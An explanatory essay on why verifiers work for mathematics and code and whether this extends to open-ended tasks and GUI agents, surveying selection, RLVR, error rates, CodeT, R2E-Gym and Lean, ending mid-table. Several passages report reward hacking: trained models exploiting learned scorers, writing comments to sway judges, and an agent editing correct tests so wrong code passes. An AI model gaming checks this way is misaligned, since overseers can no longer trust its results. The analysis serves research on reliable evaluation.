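# Why verifiers work for mathematics and code, and whether they carry over to open-ended tasks and screen actions

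## What a verifier is and what it is used for

A verifier is a procedure that decides whether an AI system's output is correct. It may be a short program that compares a number with an answer key, a set of tests for code, or a second AI model that judges the output. Some researchers use the word only for trained neural networks that stand in for a true check. The blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* notes this usage but applies the word to every kind of checker, including humans. The broader sense is more useful for comparing how checking works across tasks.

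Verifiers matter because language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, produce text partly at random. A model asked the same question twenty times may give several different answers, some right and some wrong. A developer who can check which answers are right can give users only an answer that passes, or train the model to produce more answers like it. Both methods have worked well in mathematics and programming. One common explanation is that outputs in these fields can be run and the results checked. If that is the reason, it affects how well we should expect verifiers to work for a letter, a piece of advice or a sequence of taps on a phone.

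### Selecting answers and training on them

In best-of-n selection, a model samples n answers to a problem and returns the one a verifier scores highest. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this early on in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, using GSM8K, their collection of 8,500 grade-school problems. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each by whether it reached the correct final number, and trained a second model to predict the label. On new problems, they again sampled 100 solutions and returned the one with the highest score. This improved results about as much as using a model thirty times larger. Sampling more solutions helped up to about 400 per problem, after which results got worse. They explained that a large enough search finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

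Selection can succeed only if at least one of the attempts is right. Researchers call the chance of this in n attempts coverage, and it can be much higher than the accuracy selection achieves. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) tests a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on a benchmark of competition mathematics. Coverage reaches 98 percent with enough samples, but the accuracy from picking the most common answer stays near 43 percent, so selection is the bottleneck. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found the same bottleneck when learned scoring models selected the answer, with every method leveling off before 100 samples.

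In training, verifiers are used for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. The training process samples answers, checks them, and adjusts the model so that answers like the ones that passed become more probable. In *Tulu 3*, a correct answer received a reward of 10 and anything else received 0, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Many later systems use an algorithm called GRPO, which scores each answer against other answers to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight pass, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the average is 0.25, so each passing answer scores about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing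 from that question. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, observes that GRPO therefore amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including mistakes.

A check that is available in training may not be available in selection. *Rethinking Verifiability* points out that no program can check the answer to a competition problem without the answer key. Developers have the key for their training questions, but nobody has it for a new one, so this check can be used only in training. A coding task that comes with its own tests can be checked in selection too, because the model's user can run those tests on every attempt. A wrong verdict in selection spoils one answer, whereas in training it pushes the model towards giving more answers of that kind.

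### The four parts of a verdict

This literature has no standard breakdown of how a verifier reaches a verdict, but four parts are enough to compare tasks: carrying out the output, observing the result, having a standard of correctness, and comparing the result with that standard. Zhu and Cai (2026) similarly write in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that verification for AI agents must compare the observed state with the objective, and that asking the model whether it thinks it succeeded is no substitute. Software testers call the standard the oracle, and finding one is an old problem in their field.

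| Task | Carrying out | Result to observe | Standard | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problem with a numerical answer | Nothing runs | The final number in the text | Answer key | Are the numbers equal? |
| Sorting function | The function runs on test lists | The lists it returns | Expected lists | Are the lists equal? |
| Changing a phone setting by tapping | The taps act on the phone | Screenshots, or the stored setting | An instruction in ordinary language | Does the phone's state fit the instruction? |
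| Letter of condolence | Nothing runs | The text | None that readers agree on | A reader's judgement |

*Tulu 3* checks answers to GSM8K word problems by comparing the last number the model wrote with the answer key. The check executes nothing, although the popular explanation of verifiers emphasizes execution. It works because the key is reliable. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2 percent of GSM8K problems contain serious errors. The check ignores everything before the final number, so a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning passes.

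The sorting example has all four parts. The standard is the weak one because it covers only the lists that somebody thought to include. If the only test is the list 3, 1, 2, a function that returns 1, 2, 3 for any input will pass.

On the phone, carrying out the output is easy because the taps take effect at once. Observing the result is harder, because a screenshot can show a switch in its new position without showing whether the phone saved the change or whether an earlier tap altered something else. Setting the standard also takes work, because someone has to turn an English sentence into a condition on the phone's state. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) notes that people write these checks by hand, one per task, so the checks cover only a small number of curated tasks. The checks also can't be used on old recordings, because there is no live phone to inspect.

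The letter is missing the most. No training loop can wait for or measure the comfort it brings, even if we count sending the letter as carrying it out and that comfort as the result. Two good letters to the same widow also might not share a sentence. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts creative writing among the questions with no definitive ground truth, for which the scoring model receives only the question and the answer.

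### Rules and model judges

Different kinds of verifier make the comparisons in the table's last column. A rule-based verifier is a fixed program, such as an equality test, a test suite or a formal proof checker. A model judge is a language model, or a vision-language model if there are images, that reads the output and gives a verdict. A reward model is similar to a model judge, but developers train it on human preferences to score each answer.

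*What Broke & Why* (2026) argues for rules on practical grounds. A program returns the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run, and needs no second model. A learned scorer is an approximation, and training can exploit its errors. For that reason, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used no neural reward models on reasoning tasks. It reports that such models had fallen to reward hacking, in which the system under training earns approval without doing the intended task. Its rules required mathematical answers in a fixed format, such as inside a box, and ran submitted code against prepared test cases.

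Rule-based verifiers can reject right answers that are written in a different form from the key. A program that compares strings will reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2". Gupta and Joshi report one comparison on 500 competition problems in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language-model verifier on the same benchmark rejected 16.2 percent of right answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones. Model-based verifiers usually accept many more wrong answers than rule-based ones, but not always. Gupta and Joshi also report a reward model that accepted only 2 percent of wrong answers but rejected 39.2 percent of right ones.

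Large developers now use both rules and judges. The reward system in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, and model-based verifiers for science and mathematics. The model-based verifiers beat a standard rule-based answer checker by 2 percent on average over 450 training steps. For tasks with no checkable answer, a model estimates how likely the response is to beat a fixed reference response. A judge evaluates research reports against a rubric, or list of criteria. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model being trained also serves as the judge for tasks that are hard to verify. Rubrics guide its judging, which improves through the same kind of training.

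### Checking the outcome or checking each step

Verifiers also differ in what they check. An outcome check gives one verdict on the final result, while a step check gives a verdict on each stage of the work. Outcome checks are easy to run where an answer key or a test exists, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as sparse. A failed forty-line proof, for example, gets a zero with no indication of which line was wrong. Step checks provide that information, but their verdicts usually come from a trained model, which *VeriGate* (2026) describes as open to bias and reward hacking in a way that a trustworthy check on the final answer is not.

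*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared scoring models trained on step labels with models trained on outcome labels by having each pick the best of up to 500 solutions to each math problem. The models trained on step labels did better at every amount of training data. Part of their advantage probably arose because, as in the word problem, labels based on final answers reward solutions that reach the right answer by accident. The paper acknowledges that its dataset may exaggerate this weakness of outcome labels.

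The distinction between outcome and step checks also applies to GUI agents, which are AI systems that operate a program's graphical user interface by clicking, typing and scrolling. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the agent takes in a screenshot, reasons about it in text, acts, and starts again with the next screenshot. The record of these cycles is called a trajectory. In *OSReward*, a trajectory consists of the task instruction and up to 100 steps, each with its screenshot, the agent's stated reasoning and its action. An outcome check tests whether the whole trajectory fulfilled the instruction, while a step check tests whether a single action, such as a click, did what it should have. Qian (2026), in *VisCritic*, builds a step check by comparing the screenshots from before and after an action. The two kinds of check can overlap. The human annotators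 for *OSReward* had to fail even a correct answer if the agent had not obtained or confirmed it through the software.

### Error rates and precision

Verifiers make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a wrong output that the verifier accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. A false negative is a right output that it rejects, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of right outputs that it rejects. Neither rate answers the question a user has, which is how far to trust an output that passed. That quantity is the precision, the share of accepted outputs that are right. If p is the share of all outputs that are right, then

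precision = p(1 − FNR) / (p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR)

The top line counts right outputs that pass, and the bottom line adds the wrong ones that pass with them.

When few outputs are right, even a verifier with a low FPR can accept more wrong outputs than right ones. Suppose a hypothetical verifier with an FPR of 5 percent and an FNR of 10 percent checks 10,000 outputs. If half are right, it accepts 4,500 right outputs and 250 wrong ones, for a precision of about 95 percent. If the task is hard and only 1 percent are right, it accepts 90 of the 100 right outputs and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones, and precision falls to about 15 percent. Removing every false negative would raise precision only to 17 percent, while cutting the FPR to 1 percent would raise it to 48 percent.

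*Large Language Monkeys* reports success rates that low, with some problems on which 1 percent of samples or fewer were correct. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) concludes that, for training data, the more attempts a model needs before one passes, the more likely the passing answer is a false positive.

Drawing more samples does not solve this problem. Iyengar shows that if the system picks at random among accepted answers, its chance of returning a right one is the precision multiplied by the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer. More samples raise the second factor towards 1 but do not change the precision. At a 1 percent success rate, assuming every attempt has the same odds, 100 attempts contain at least one right answer 63 percent of the time. With the invented verifier, the system returns a right answer only 15 percent of the time, and a million attempts would not improve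 on that. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) also accounts for the harm done by false positives, and finds that the best number of attempts is zero if that harm is large enough relative to the benefit of a correct answer.

Training is less sensitive to false positives than selection is, as long as the errors are random. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so false positives that fall randomly among wrong answers tend to cancel out. According to Gupta and Joshi, such errors multiply the learning signal by 1 − FPR − FNR, which is 0.85 for the invented verifier, however rare success is. A verifier with 15 percent precision could therefore be useless for selection but still help train a model, though more slowly. If the verifier instead wrongly accepts answers that contain a particular phrase or follow a particular format, the model can learn to produce such answers,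 and the false positive rate rises as training goes on.

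## The case that running the output is what makes verification work

*BacktrackAgent* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a paper on phone agents, argues in its appendix that a main reason verifiers are effective in mathematics and programming is that a computer can execute both mathematical expressions and code, and "the results after execution reflect the quality of generation". The paper extends this point to GUI agents, whose taps and scrolls are also executed and leave a visible result.

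1. Verifiers work well where a computer can execute the output and the result reflects the output's quality.
2. A computer can execute mathematical expressions and programs, and the results reflect their quality.
3. This is a main reason why verifiers work well in mathematics and programming.
4. A phone or computer can also execute each action of a GUI agent, and the agent can observe the page that follows.
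5. Changes in the page can reflect whether the action was relevant to the task and effective.
6. Verifiers should therefore work for GUI actions too.

The argument needs both the general rule in step 1 and the conclusion in step 6, but Wu and colleagues leave them implicit. The rule has two conditions, and an output can meet one without the other. For example, a program that prints the wrong total is still executable, but running it doesn't show whether it is any good until someone compares the total with the right one. Step 5 claims only that page changes *can* reflect whether an action was good, which is weaker than the claim about programs in step 2. Wu and colleagues also gave their agent a trained model to judge whether each page change helped.

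The part of step 2 about mathematics has little support. They cite, among other works, the study by Cobbe and colleagues, whose verifier scored the text of a solution without running anything. The evidence from programming is much better, and most of it goes back to three methods from 2022 and 2023.

### How code generators came to use execution

Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, ran programs on a very large scale to choose among them. DeepMind's AlphaCode system tackled programming contests, where competitors receive a problem in ordinary language with some example inputs and their correct outputs. The organisers then judge each submission on hidden tests. In one problem, the program has to decide whether someone typing a string could produce a second string by pressing backspace instead of typing some of the letters. The example gives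 four pairs of strings and the correct answers: yes, no, no and yes.

AlphaCode sampled up to a million programs for each problem. It ran them all on the example tests and discarded every program that gave a wrong output, which removed about 99 percent. Thousands could still remain, but the researchers allowed only ten submissions per problem. Many of the remaining programs were the same solution written in different ways, so AlphaCode ran them on new inputs generated by a separate model and grouped programs that gave identical outputs. It then submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest group. Li and colleagues think this order works because a program can be wrong in many ways, while correct programs tend to behave alike.

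AlphaCode solved 34.2 percent of the problems in one test collection with ten submissions chosen from a million samples. When the researchers picked the ten at random without filtering, the solve rate stayed flat however many programs they sampled.

The grouping step is good evidence for the executability view because it uses no right answers. The model that generated the extra inputs did not supply the correct outputs, so AlphaCode could compare programs only with one another. Grouping still raised the solve rate from 31.8 to 34.2 percent. Running a program can therefore be informative even without right answers, although the gain was modest and came on top of filtering, which does use them.

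Most people who ask a model for code do not supply example tests. *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) therefore has the model write both the programs and the tests. Given the function's header and the beginning of a test, the model fills in plausible inputs and expected outputs. Some of the programs and tests are wrong. CodeT runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. Each group's score is the number of programs in it multiplied by the number of tests they pass.

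Suppose the task is to write a function f that returns the square of a number. The model has produced three programs and five tests:

| Generated test | A: n times n | B: n to the power 2 | C: n plus n |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(0) = 0 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| f(2) = 4 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| f(1) = 1 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| f(1) = 2 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| f(3) = 6 | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Program C passes four tests, more than any other, because the model made the same mistake in the program and in two of the tests. A and B both pass the same three tests. Their group scores 2 × 3 = 6 and C scores 1 × 4 = 4, so CodeT returns A or B.

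The same thing happened on a real problem, which asked whether all numbers in a list are below a threshold. A group of 61 correct programs passed 218 tests, while a group of 30 programs that mishandled numbers equal to the threshold passed 226. Multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests passed gave the correct group the higher score, 13,298 to 6,780.

CodeT assumes that wrong programs rarely agree with each other. This assumption fails when the model misreads a problem the same way in several programs. One problem asked for the "sum" of the first and last values in a list, and four programs that added up the whole list outscored three correct ones. On 53 of 164 test problems, one of the models had written a correct program but CodeT did not rank it first.

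On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, CodeT raised the success rate of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 model from 47.0 to 65.8 percent. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also tried AlphaCode's grouping, which ignores the expected outputs, and it reached 55.1 percent. Comparing the programs' behaviour with one another therefore added about 8 points, and using the model's guesses at the right outputs added almost 11 more. Better guesses helped further on another set of short problems, where a weak model called InCoder went from 34.4 to 50.3 percent when CodeT used tests written by code-davinci-002 instead of InCoder's own. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) still uses CodeT as a baseline, and *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses the agreement between programs and tests to discard invalid tests.

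### Repairing a program from its results

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, used execution to fix a program instead of choosing among many. The model writes a program and a computer runs it on tests. If a test fails, the model receives the result, such as an error message or wrong return value, and writes a new version. In some variants, it also explains its code line by line before revising. The loop stops when the program passes or after ten rounds, and most successful repairs took no more than three.

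One of their experiments comes close to isolating the effect of running the code. GPT-4 had to translate 560 functions from C++ into Python, with ten tests for each function. It got 77.3 percent right on the first attempt. Repair with test results and explanations raised this to 90.4 percent. When the model had to judge its programs without running them, the best variant reached only 78.4 percent. The problem description lists the tests with their expected values, so the model apparently still had the standard of correctness but lacked information about what its program did.

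The effect was smaller on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems. GPT-4's score rose from 72.8 to 80.6 percent with execution and to 76.4 percent when it only reread its code, so rereading alone gave nearly half the gain.

Running the code can also do harm if the tests are wrong. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) compared repair using a benchmark's own tests with repair using ten tests that the model had written. On HumanEval, two rounds of repair with the benchmark's tests raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 94.5 to 97.6 percent, while two rounds with the model's tests lowered it to 87.2 percent. The programs ran in both cases. About 89 percent of the model's tests had the right expected output, but only 57 percent of problems had a fully correct set of tests. A correct program that fails a faulty test goes back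 for repair, and the model may then break it.

The same researchers tried a version without expected outputs, in which the model saw only how the variables changed as its program ran. This usually helped a little. GPT-4o, for example, went from 46.0 to 47.6 percent on contest problems. As with AlphaCode's groups, running the code helped by itself, but much less than running it with reliable tests.

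Newer systems let the model revise the tests as well as the code. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), the model can change either or both after a failure. It can then correct a faulty test, but it can also alter a correct test so that a wrong program passes.

### What running adds to reading

These methods suggest three reasons to prefer a verifier that runs the output to one that reads it. The most important is that running a program shows how it behaves, which is hard to judge from its text. Li and colleagues point out that changing a single character can completely change what a program does, and that two solutions to the same problem can look very different. In the threshold problem above, the wrong programs rejected only numbers greater than the threshold, when they should also have rejected numbers equal to it. This is the difference between writing ">" and ">=", which a reader can easily miss but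 one test with a number equal to the threshold exposes.

The result of running code also does not depend on what its author says about it. A comment claiming that a function handles every special case has no effect on what the function returns. A model judge that reads the comment may give it some weight, however, and a model in training can learn to write comments that raise its scores from such judges.

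Finally, a computer can easily repeat a run from the same starting point. It can give a million contest programs the same input, each in a fresh process, so one program's failure doesn't affect the next one's chances. This makes large-scale sampling practical and comparisons fair, and it lets other people reproduce a verdict. Many actions outside a computer can't be repeated this way. If a company sends a customer twenty versions of an apology, it can't compare them fairly, because each one affects how the customer reacts to the next.

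*DeepSeek-R1* reports that its developers avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks partly because of reward hacking and partly because retraining a reward model takes substantial computing power and complicates training. A test suite needs no retraining as the model improves, although a better model may find gaps in it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, which describes the model that DeepSeek-R1 started from, had already called rule-based checks "resistant to manipulation or exploitation".

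DeepSeek also used some learned rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that a later stage of training added model-based rewards for helpfulness and safety while keeping rules for reasoning. According to the survey, the learned rewards were less risky by then because the earlier stages had given the model a solid basis in reasoning.

This choice of rewards only partly supports the executability view. DeepSeek's reasons for favouring fixed rules over learned scorers apply equally to rules that execute nothing, such as matching a mathematical answer to a key. Successful training is also imperfect evidence that the rules were responsible for the improvement. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), another survey, reports a finding that for some models, such as Qwen2.5-Math, random or incorrect rewards can work as well as correct ones.

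### A direct comparison on real software

The best test of the view would apply both sorts of verifier to the same outputs. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) did this with real software bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. In this benchmark, an AI agent receives a project's code and a user's description of a problem. The agent looks through the code, edits it, runs commands and submits a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. Hidden tests are then run on the patch to check whether it solves the problem.

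The agent solved 34.4 percent of the problems with one attempt at each. With 26 attempts per problem, it produced at least one correct patch for 64.4 percent of them, which is the highest score any verifier could reach by choosing among those patches.

The verifier that ran the code first used the project's existing tests to discard patches that broke working features. A second agent, trained for the purpose, then wrote new tests for the reported bug. This agent could explore the project and run code while writing them. Each patch's score was the number of new tests it passed.

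The other verifier was a language model that did not run any code. The researchers trained it on 5,700 attempts, half of them successful. It read the problem, the patch and the agent's full trajectory (its thoughts, its commands and their output), then estimated the probability that the patch was right.

| How the verifier chose among 26 patches | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Running tests | 43.7% |
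| Reading the patch and trajectory | 42.8% |
| Reading the patch alone | 37.6% |
| Combining tests with reading | 51.0% |

Running the code was only 0.9 points better than reading about it, a difference of four or five of the benchmark's 500 problems. If the simplest version of the executability view were right, and running is what makes verification work, the gap should have been much larger.

Jain and colleagues attribute the result to the quality of the tests. On most problems, fewer than 20 percent of the generated tests gave different results for the best correct patch and the best incorrect one. Many tests failed to reproduce the bug, so they passed even on the unrepaired code. Others contained errors and failed on the correct patch. A few, up to 10 percent on some problems, were what the researchers call toxic, because they passed an incorrect patch and failed a correct one. When several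 patches pass the same number of tests, the score can't be used to choose between them.

The reading verifier gave each patch a probability rather than a whole number of passes, so two patches rarely tied. But Jain and colleagues conclude that it relied heavily on the agent's thoughts, because it did considerably worse when it saw only the patch, even though the patch alone determines whether the bug is fixed. They also found that when the verifier approved one incorrect patch, it gave the most attention to two passages in which the agent announced that it had reproduced the problem and that its fix worked.

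The evidence for this danger of relying on the author's account is less clear than it looks. The trajectory contains the output of the commands the agent ran, including its own test results. Removing the trajectory removed this output along with the agent's thoughts, so the drop from 42.8 to 37.6 percent does not show how much the verifier relied on either. The reading verifier therefore also had some second-hand evidence from execution. The attention analysis is more direct evidence of reliance on the agent's claims, but a single approved patch cannot show how common the problem is.

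The combined verifier first drops the patches that the reading verifier scores lowest, then adds the two scores for each remaining patch. Suppose three patches remain. The first passes eight tests and gets a probability of 0.3 from the reading verifier, the second passes eight and gets 0.9, and the third passes seven and gets 0.95. Their totals are 8.3, 8.9 and 7.95, so the second wins. Because the probability is never more than 1, the number of tests passed nearly always determines the winner, and the reading verifier breaks ties.

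The combined verifier's success rate of 51.0 percent suggests that the two verifiers made different mistakes. Combining the reading verifier with only the project's existing tests gave 47.4 percent, so the newly written tests accounted for the other 3.6 points. This result supports the executability view more strongly than the near-tie between the separate verifiers does, because execution supplied information that a model could not get from reading, even when it had seen the agent's own test results. The comparison does not support using execution alone.

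### Machine-checked proof

Formal mathematics is the strongest case of automatic verification. People and AI systems can write definitions, theorems and proofs in Lean, a programming language. Its kernel, a small core program, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and from results it has already accepted. The verdict does not depend on who wrote the proof or how convincing it sounds, and anyone can repeat the check on another computer.

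A proof can also cover cases that no set of tests could. Ten tests of a sorting function show what it does with ten lists, while a Lean proof can establish that it sorts every possible list.

Lean cannot check whether a theorem matches what its author meant. Suppose the author of a sorting function states only that its output is always in ascending order. A function that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies this statement, and Lean will accept a proof that it does. The author also has to state that the output contains the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

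The same problem exists in pure mathematics. Fermat's last theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If someone writes this in Lean and forgets to exclude zero, 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample. Lean will correctly certify that the statement is false, although the real theorem is true.

If an AI company published a Lean proof of a famous conjecture, mathematicians could know that the proof was valid without following the argument or trusting the company's models. A person who understands the subject would still have to read the formal statement, and the definitions it uses, to confirm that they express the conjecture. This is usually far less work than checking the proof.

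Lean is reliable, but it does not fit the executability view neatly. Its kernel checks the text of a proof step by step and compares what the proof establishes with a statement that someone wrote beforehand. It does not run the proof to see what it produces, as a computer runs a sorting function. In a sense, Lean verifies by reading. It succeeds where model judges often fail because its rules are exact and the statement leaves nothing open to interpretation.

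## The case that a standard of correctness matters more than running

Many verifiers in mathematics, like Lean's kernel, check an output without running it. This suggests another explanation of why verifiers work in mathematics and programming. Running an output produces a result, but judging whether that result is right requires a standard to compare it with. On this view, verifiers work well in both fields because the fields have clear standards of correctness that take little effort to apply, and running the output is only one way to apply them.

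The word-problem study by Cobbe and colleagues, which Wu and colleagues cite in support of executability, fits the rival explanation better.

### A verifier that only reads

Cobbe and colleagues built their verifier from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. After each word or word fragment of a written solution, the verifier estimated the probability that the solution was correct. Its training labels depended only on whether a solution's final number matched the known answer.

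The study did use a calculator. GPT-3 often got arithmetic wrong, so the researchers trained the model that wrote the solutions to put its calculations in special brackets. When the model reached the equals sign, a Python program calculated the result and inserted it. The calculator improved the solutions but was not used to judge them.

A wrong solution can consist entirely of correct calculations. In one problem, Bob spends $27,000 on books for three schools, at $500 per hundred books, and the solver must find how many books each school gets. One verifier's top-ranked solution divided 27,000 by 500 to get 54 books, then divided by 3 to get 18. Both divisions are right, but each $500 buys a hundred books, so the answer is 1,800. Rerunning the arithmetic would not expose the mistake, but comparing 18 with the answer key would.

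In 2021, the verifier helped about as much as using a much larger model, but only when there were enough training problems. The researchers believe that with too few, the verifier overfitted to the correct answers before it learned what correct reasoning looks like. Its skill therefore came from the answer key used in training, though it had no key for the new problems it judged.

RLVR for mathematics usually compares the model's answer directly with an answer key, as in the training of Tulu 3 and DeepSeek-R1. The verifier may do some algebra to establish that 1/2 and 0.5 are equal, but it doesn't run the solution, which is just text.

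Some problems can be checked without an answer key. Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024), in *Specifications*, distinguish a description of what a task should achieve from a description of how to verify a solution. For "solve x³ − x = 0" the two are the same, because anyone can substitute a proposed value into the equation. Substitution is closer to running the answer than comparing it with a key would be, but the equation is still the standard of correctness. That standard is incomplete if the task is to find every solution, because a model that gave only the value 1 would pass without finding 0 and −1.

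### Where the right answer comes from

Software testers can run a program a million times without knowing what it should have returned, a difficulty they call the oracle problem. In 1982, the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker pointed out that people often write a program because they don't know the answer, so a tester has nothing to compare the output with.

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines a test oracle D as a function that takes a record of inputs and responses, a, and returns true or false. It compares D with an imaginary oracle G, the ground truth, which is always right. D is sound if everything it accepts is right (D(a) ⇒ G(a)), which means it has no false positives. D is complete if it accepts everything that is right (G(a) ⇒ D(a)), which means it has no false negatives. In general, a real oracle cannot be both, although either is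 easy to achieve alone, since an oracle that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

Barr and colleagues also describe more progress on generating test inputs automatically than on checking the program's responses. Nearly four decades of research on input generation had produced many advances, but none of them provided a way to determine whether a response was correct. Without a specification or a substitute for one, a person had to check each response.

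Language models can now write a test's expected responses, so we need a reason to believe those responses are correct. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, reviewed 83 studies and classified each by its source of authority, meaning what a person would cite to defend a verdict. Their running example is a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. It should answer no for 1900, because years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400.

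| Source of authority | Why the function should return "no" for 1900 | Studies using it as the main source |
|---|---|---|
| Written specification | The documented rule excludes 1900 | 35 |
| Current code or its existing tests | The code returns "no" today | 17 |
| The model's own knowledge | The model believes 1900 was not a leap year | 17 |
| A person | A reviewer judges that "no" is right | 7 |
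| A separate implementation | Another program returns "no" | 5 |
| An earlier version | The last release returned "no" | 2 |
| Crashes and malformed output | No reason: "yes" would pass too | 0 |

The source of a test's expected answers determines which mistakes it can catch. If the current code wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year, a test based on that code will require the wrong answer. It will flag a later change in behaviour, including a correct repair, but not the original bug.

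The most common way to reach a verdict, used in 56 of the 83 studies, was to run assertions, lines of code that state a condition the output must meet. Researchers used assertions with all six sources that served as a study's main source. In six studies, the assertions rested mainly on the model's own knowledge. Such a test runs and returns a clear pass or fail, just as a test based on a written rule does, but its expected value is only the model's own answer.

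Mughal and Bilal show that running a check and having a good standard of correctness are separate matters. They don't show which matters more, because they rank the sources by conceptual argument and did not compare error rates. They also accept that a faulty specification can be a worse guide than a well-tested second program.

Huang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Nexus*, asked GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, to write complete tests from function descriptions in seven benchmarks. They checked each faulty test by hand to see whether its input was invalid or its expected output was wrong. On six of the benchmarks, between 80 and 91 percent of the faulty tests had a wrong expected output. On the seventh, none had an invalid input.

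This imbalance makes sense because almost any list is a valid input for a sorting function, but only one output is correct for each list. More computing power for running tests would not help, since the computer can run a faulty test as easily as a sound one. The exact percentages deserve little weight because they come from one small model and could be based on as few as 9 faulty tests on one benchmark and 13 on another.

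### Answer keys and tests as work done in advance

The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) proposes a general rule in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. According to verifier's law, the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. Wei gives five conditions:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- It is possible to check many solutions at the same time.
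- The verdicts track the quality of the solutions closely.
- It is easy to rank solutions to the same problem by quality.

None of these conditions requires running the output. Agreement and accuracy depend mostly on the standard of correctness, and running the output helps mainly with speed and scale.

Wei also argues that people can make a task easier to verify by doing some of the work beforehand. Checking an answer to a competition problem is trivial with the answer key. Checking code by reading it is tedious, but a good set of tests makes checking quick. Sometimes preparation helps only a little. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a checker can confirm many answers from a list of famous ones but still has to look up any other name.

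Preparing an answer key can be laborious. For GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues hired people to write problems and solutions, then had other workers solve every problem again. Where the answers differed, they fixed or discarded the problem. When they repeated the check on a smaller set, workers still disagreed on 1.7 percent of the problems. Once the key exists, checking another answer takes almost no work, which makes the key so useful for training.

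Other standards are part of the task itself. Wei gives the example of finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons with sides of length one, the kind of problem that Google's AlphaEvolve system works on. A program can check that the eleven hexagons fit without overlapping and measure the outer one, which should be as small as possible, without anyone knowing the best arrangement in advance.

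Wei's evidence for the law is weaker than the examples. Wei observes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI systems have solved most of them, but adds that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-verify tasks, so their history can't show how much slower progress on such tasks would have been.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

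Many of the tasks Wei describes are easier to check than to do. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve and moments to check. Wei also gives exceptions: fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and testing whether a new diet benefits people would take years, although anyone can propose one in a sentence.

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people believe checking is generally easier than solving because they draw on a biased sample of problems. Computer scientists often discuss NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most of them believe that some NP problems are hard to solve. Checking is easier than solving for those problems, but only because NP excludes problems whose solutions are hard to check.

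Wentworth's counterexample is a program that halts, meaning it eventually stops. Writing one is trivial, but no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it halts.

The question of whether a program will ever stop is a problem for both explanations of why verifiers work. The program can be run, and "it stops" is an exact standard. Running the program settles the question if it stops, but a program still running after a year might stop the next day or never. A clear standard is therefore not enough when applying it would take too long.

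Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that people who delegate work rarely have to judge every possible output. They can reject anything unclear and ask for a program that obviously halts. If they want a pile of sand more than six inches tall and get one that measures 6.0000001 inches, they can ask for a taller one. Wentworth answered that this is less reassuring when the producer might be trying to deceive the checker. For example, it is easier to write secure software than to establish that someone else's software is secure.

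Christiano agreed about arbitrary software but pointed out that a specific flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone has identified it, and that AI systems could help find flaws. Another participant objected that fixing reported flaws one by one never shows that none remain. Wentworth later traced much of the difference between his outlook and Christiano's, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, to whether verification is generally easy. If it is, people can safely delegate far more work.

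How hard an answer is to check depends largely on what its producer supplies. One commenter gave the example of a semiprime, a number that is the product of two primes. Anyone can make a large one by multiplying two primes, but recognising it from the product alone is very hard. If the maker also supplies the two primes, a computer can quickly confirm that they are prime and that their product matches. Lean benefits in the same way because it only has to check a proof that someone else has found.

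### Four kinds of task

If executability and an agreed standard are separate properties, there should be tasks with one and not the other:

| | Agreed standard | No agreed standard |
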